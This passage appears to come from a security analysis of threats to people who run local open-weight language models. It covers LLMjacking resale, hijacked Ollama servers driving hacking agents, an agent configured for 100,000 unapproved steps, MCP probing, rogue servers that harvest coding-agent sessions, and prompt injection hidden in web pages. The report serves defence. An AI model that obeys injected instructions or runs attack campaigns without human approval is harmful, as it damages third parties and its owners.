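| Physical leaks and faults | – | The cache attack, leftover graphics memory, bit flips on NVIDIA cards | Recovering words from electromagnetic emissions |

The rows follow, from top to bottom, the order that the five factors suggest for someone who runs an open-weight model. The classes describe the strength of the evidence, not the danger to an owner. For example, bit flips work on real graphics cards, but malware that can run the attack on a home computer can usually read the owner's files instead.

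### Reselling access to models

Security companies call the unauthorised use of someone else's language model "LLMjacking". *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a business built on it. The authors' company, Pillar Security, observed the business through decoys between December 2025 and January 2026. Bots first searched the internet for AI servers that required no login, including Ollama servers. Computers linked to a marketplace called silver.inc then tested each server by listing its models, trying common placeholder keys and judging the quality of its answers. The marketplace sold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60% below the normal price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency.

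It's unclear how much of this trade used home servers. Resellers probably care more about commercial models, and evidence from another set of decoys supports this. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, reported in *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* that two internet addresses began a large search on 28 December 2025, testing for more than 70 models from all the major makers. They sent harmless questions, such as how many states the United States has, probably to learn which model answered. GreyNoise concluded that whoever ran the search was looking for badly configured proxies, programs that pass requests on to somebody's paid account.

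Those accounts are worth far more than a home computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts victims' fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that some victims lost more than $100,000 in a single day. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) mentions a service that charges about $60 a month for unlimited use and that Google believes runs on stolen keys. By comparison, a home computer drawing 300 watts all day uses about $1.44 of electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

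Attackers still try home servers because they don't have to search for them separately. Most AI programs accept requests in the same format, as Markovic (2026) explains in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, so one scan can find both a company's paid gateway and a hobbyist's Ollama server.

### Using a hijacked model to attack others

Some attackers use the model themselves. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes one case that the security company Sysdig recorded. On 12 June 2026, someone connected an automated hacking tool to an open Ollama server and ran it for about eight and a half hours. The tool prompted the model to identify the software on a target, match it to known flaws, write a test for each flaw and pick out passwords from captured files. It also requested three commercial models by name, although Ollama does not supply them. The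 user had apparently pointed a tool that could run on paid services at a free server with no quota.

The tool's targets were all on private networks and included practice applications the user had set up. Clark acknowledges that the tool may have had a legitimate purpose, although taking the computing power was still illegal. The case is good evidence that computing power was stolen, but not that anyone broke into a third party's systems.

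Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes a more worrying attempt. On 20 March 2026, someone sent a decoy Ollama server the full instructions for an automated hacking agent and told it to attack a well-known French auction site. Zenity Labs blocked the attempt. A day earlier, another person had sent definitions for 150 hacking tools, but no target, to one of its decoys.

*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Symantec's researchers found an agent designed to run a whole attack campaign. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval and defined about 74 tools for jobs such as scanning the internet, stealing passwords and managing infected computers. The agent was also supposed to install cryptocurrency-mining software. Symantec's decoy recorded the instructions without carrying them out, so these figures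 describe the operators' plans rather than their results.

Besides saving such attackers money, a hijacked model makes their requests appear to come from the server's owner, and no provider can close their account. The owner may notice only that the computer is busy. Clark points out that people who leave a server open by accident are unlikely to be watching its logs.

### Looking for more than a model

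Many visitors to an open server want something other than the model, either on that server or on systems connected to it. Lenhard found that visitors from 1,362 IP addresses searched the decoy servers for passwords, keys and configuration files, while visitors from 630 tried to use a model. In about 40 requests, visitors tried to create a model from a system file, which could reveal the file's contents on a vulnerable server.

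By late January 2026, about 60% of the attack traffic at Pillar's decoys was aimed at finding servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. Such a server may give access to files, databases or a command line. Cohen and Fogel treat these probes as a separate campaign and found no confirmed link to silver.inc. Sekoia, another security company, ran a decoy of Flowise, a program for building agents. One attacker stole credentials from the decoy and tried to misuse its agent.

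An attacker can also use the server to attack its users. Lenhard saw attempts to replace the model on a decoy server with another one. An attacker who controls the server's answers could change the tool requests in them to run commands on users' computers.

The victims may not know the server's owner. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes how someone found a decoy model server and offered it to others as part of a "free" AI service. A real coding agent then connected to it and sent its session history, output from the user's files and a list of its tools. The researchers who ran the decoy didn't misuse this information, but a criminal in their position could have.

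### How fast attackers arrive

Cohen and Fogel found that silver.inc usually tested a server two to eight hours after public scanning activity. Lenhard's decoys received their first malicious request after about the same length of time. A stranger may therefore find a port that is open for only one afternoon, even if nobody manages to use it.

Attackers also react quickly to newly published flaws. Agile Brand Guide's *Zenity Labs Reveals How Attackers are Weaponizing Enterprise AI Infrastructure*, a press release, reports hundreds of attempts to use a critical flaw in LiteLLM on the day its developers fixed it. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to different models. Companies use it more than home users do, but anyone running it who checked for updates only once a month could have remained exposed for weeks after the attacks began.

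### What the honeypot counts measure

Security companies call their decoys honeypots. The main counts from honeypots look large, but each needs some interpretation.

| Source | Period | Count | What to keep in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions | Two addresses produced 88% of them in eleven days |
| Cohen and Fogel | 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026 | 35,000 sessions | They came from several separate attackers |
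| Markovic, on Symantec's decoy | Up to October 2026 | Over 127,000 requests | Most were searches or attempts with stolen keys |
| Lenhard | Four weeks from late October 2026 | 426,832 requests | About three quarters only gathered information |

A session can contain several requests, so the totals can't be compared directly. They also aren't fully independent, because GreyNoise and Pillar both counted activity from the same attacker. One of GreyNoise's two busy addresses produced 30,514 sessions, about a third of its total, and Cohen and Fogel link that address to silver.inc.

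Some of the visitors were probably not criminals. GreyNoise recorded another campaign that used Ollama's download function to make servers connect to outside addresses, and judged that security researchers or bug bounty hunters were behind it. Similar tests might explain some of the suspicious downloads that Rapid7 found on real servers.

Honeypots also attract attention by design. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a study of attacks on ordinary servers, made its honeypots easy to find through Shodan and Censys, two search engines for internet-connected devices. Companies that publish honeypot counts often sell protection against the same attacks, which gives them a reason to stress large numbers. Rapid7 found signs of outside access on more than half of the open Ollama servers it scanned. This is better evidence for ranking reachable servers as the first target, because those servers belonged to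 real owners.

### Downloads, saved data and hostile content

Malicious downloads are a strong second. They reach fewer people than a scan does, but each success can give the attacker the whole computer, including passwords and cryptocurrency. Malicious GGUF files seem to be rare, since the Malspark scan found only five repositories with them. Ordinary software packages are a bigger problem. Resilient Cyber (2026) reports that the software company Sonatype counted more than 454,000 new malicious open-source packages in a year. Most of these probably have nothing to do with AI, but people who run models from Python install packages from the same kinds of public registries.

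The evidence slightly favours placing saved data next, ahead of hostile content. Criminals already use credential-stealing malware, and adding an AI program's folder to its search takes almost no extra work. At least one OpenClaw user has already lost keys to this kind of malware. The five factors suggest the opposite order, because anyone can send hostile content by email.

Attackers use prompt injection outside the laboratory. Last Week in AI reports that in March 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the first observations of hidden instructions on real websites. But such pages can target any AI system that reads the web, including cloud services, and their existence doesn't show that an attack on a local agent succeeded. The evidence about saved data also rests on very few cases, so the ranking of saved data and prompt injection could easily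 reverse.

Attacks on training data and physical attacks rank much lower for most owners. A public model's training data doesn't belong to the person who runs the model, so extracting it harms the writers or people named in the data. An attacker with the access that most physical attacks require could usually take saved chats with much less effort.

### The case for putting model theft first

Academic researchers give model theft much more attention than this order suggests, as the many defences against it show. They have good reason to, because theft is harder to count than open servers, which anyone can scan for. Someone who copies a model from an app on their own phone leaves nothing in a server log, and the maker may never find out.

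A lack of reported thefts is therefore weak evidence that thefts are rare. If investigators notice one theft in 10,000 and 5,000 take place, the chance that they notice none is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI-assisted attacks. Security software often can't detect attackers' use of AI, so the true number of these attacks is probably higher than any company can prove.

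The five factors also make theft attractive to attackers. Copying an unencrypted model may take a few hours, the copier has almost no chance of being caught, and copying can avoid a large licence fee. The shared licences that Sun and colleagues found are what we would expect if companies were copying models, although some may have been legitimate.

Theft probably ranks first for a company that sells such a model. This conflicts less than it seems to with a ranking for people who run open-weight models, because the victims are different.

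Model theft may not be the most common attack overall, because a stolen model is valuable mainly to someone who can use or sell it, whereas almost any criminal can use a stolen password or free computing power. Small general-purpose language models are poor targets for theft, since similar ones can be downloaded for free. The best targets are specialised models, such as those that check identities or detect fraud.

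### Separate orders for phones, computers and home servers

The order in which targets are attacked depends on the device, mainly because different attackers can reach different devices. These rankings are judgements based on the evidence above, and the ranking for phones has the least support from real-world attacks.

| Place | Phone | Personal computer | Home server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hostile messages and pictures | Downloaded files and packages | The model server, if strangers can reach it |
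| 2 | Proprietary models | Saved user data | Downloaded files and packages |
| 3 | Downloaded apps and model files | Hostile content read by an agent | Hostile content read by an agent |
| 4 | Saved user data | The model server | Saved user data |
| 5 | Training data | Proprietary models | Training data |
| 6 | Physical leaks and faults | Training data | Physical leaks and faults |
| 7 | The model server | Physical leaks and faults | Proprietary models |

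On phones, attacks through incoming messages rank first. Phones rarely serve models to other devices, and their operating systems keep apps' files apart, but sending a message to a phone is cheap, and scammers already do it in bulk. The tests on SafetyCore and Apple's message filter show that message content can fool a model on the phone. Theft of proprietary models ranks second because phone apps contain many of them, but it harms the models' makers, so a phone's owner can leave it out of the ranking.

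The model server on a personal computer is usually hard for strangers to reach, and they gain more by persuading the owner to install a harmful file. Such a download often leads to the theft of saved data as well, so guarding against it also helps protect that data.

Home servers run all day, and their owners often want to use them from elsewhere. If the owner opens the model's port to the internet, the port is by far the most likely point of attack. If the server accepts connections only through a virtual private network, downloads are the most likely point of attack. Saved data ranks lower than it does on a personal computer because people seldom browse the web or open email attachments on a server.

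### What would change the order

Stealing weights would become a higher priority for attackers if a company shipped a proprietary model on phones, and it was clearly better than any free one. A copy would be worth more but still cost little to make, so organised groups might buy phones just to extract the weights. Strong TEE protection on most phones would counter this by making each attempt much more expensive.

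Training data would become a more attractive target if phones and laptops routinely tuned models on their owners' messages. Credential-stealing malware could collect the resulting small adapter files as easily as passwords, and criminals could examine them later on their own computers. Few people currently have adapter files worth stealing.

If more people let agents spend money or send email without approval, hostile content would become more profitable. A few confirmed thefts of this kind would be enough to rank hostile content above saved data, and perhaps above downloads.

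Safer defaults could make attackers less likely to target open servers first. If runtimes blocked outside connections until the owner set a password, scanners would find fewer usable servers, though old installations would take years to disappear.
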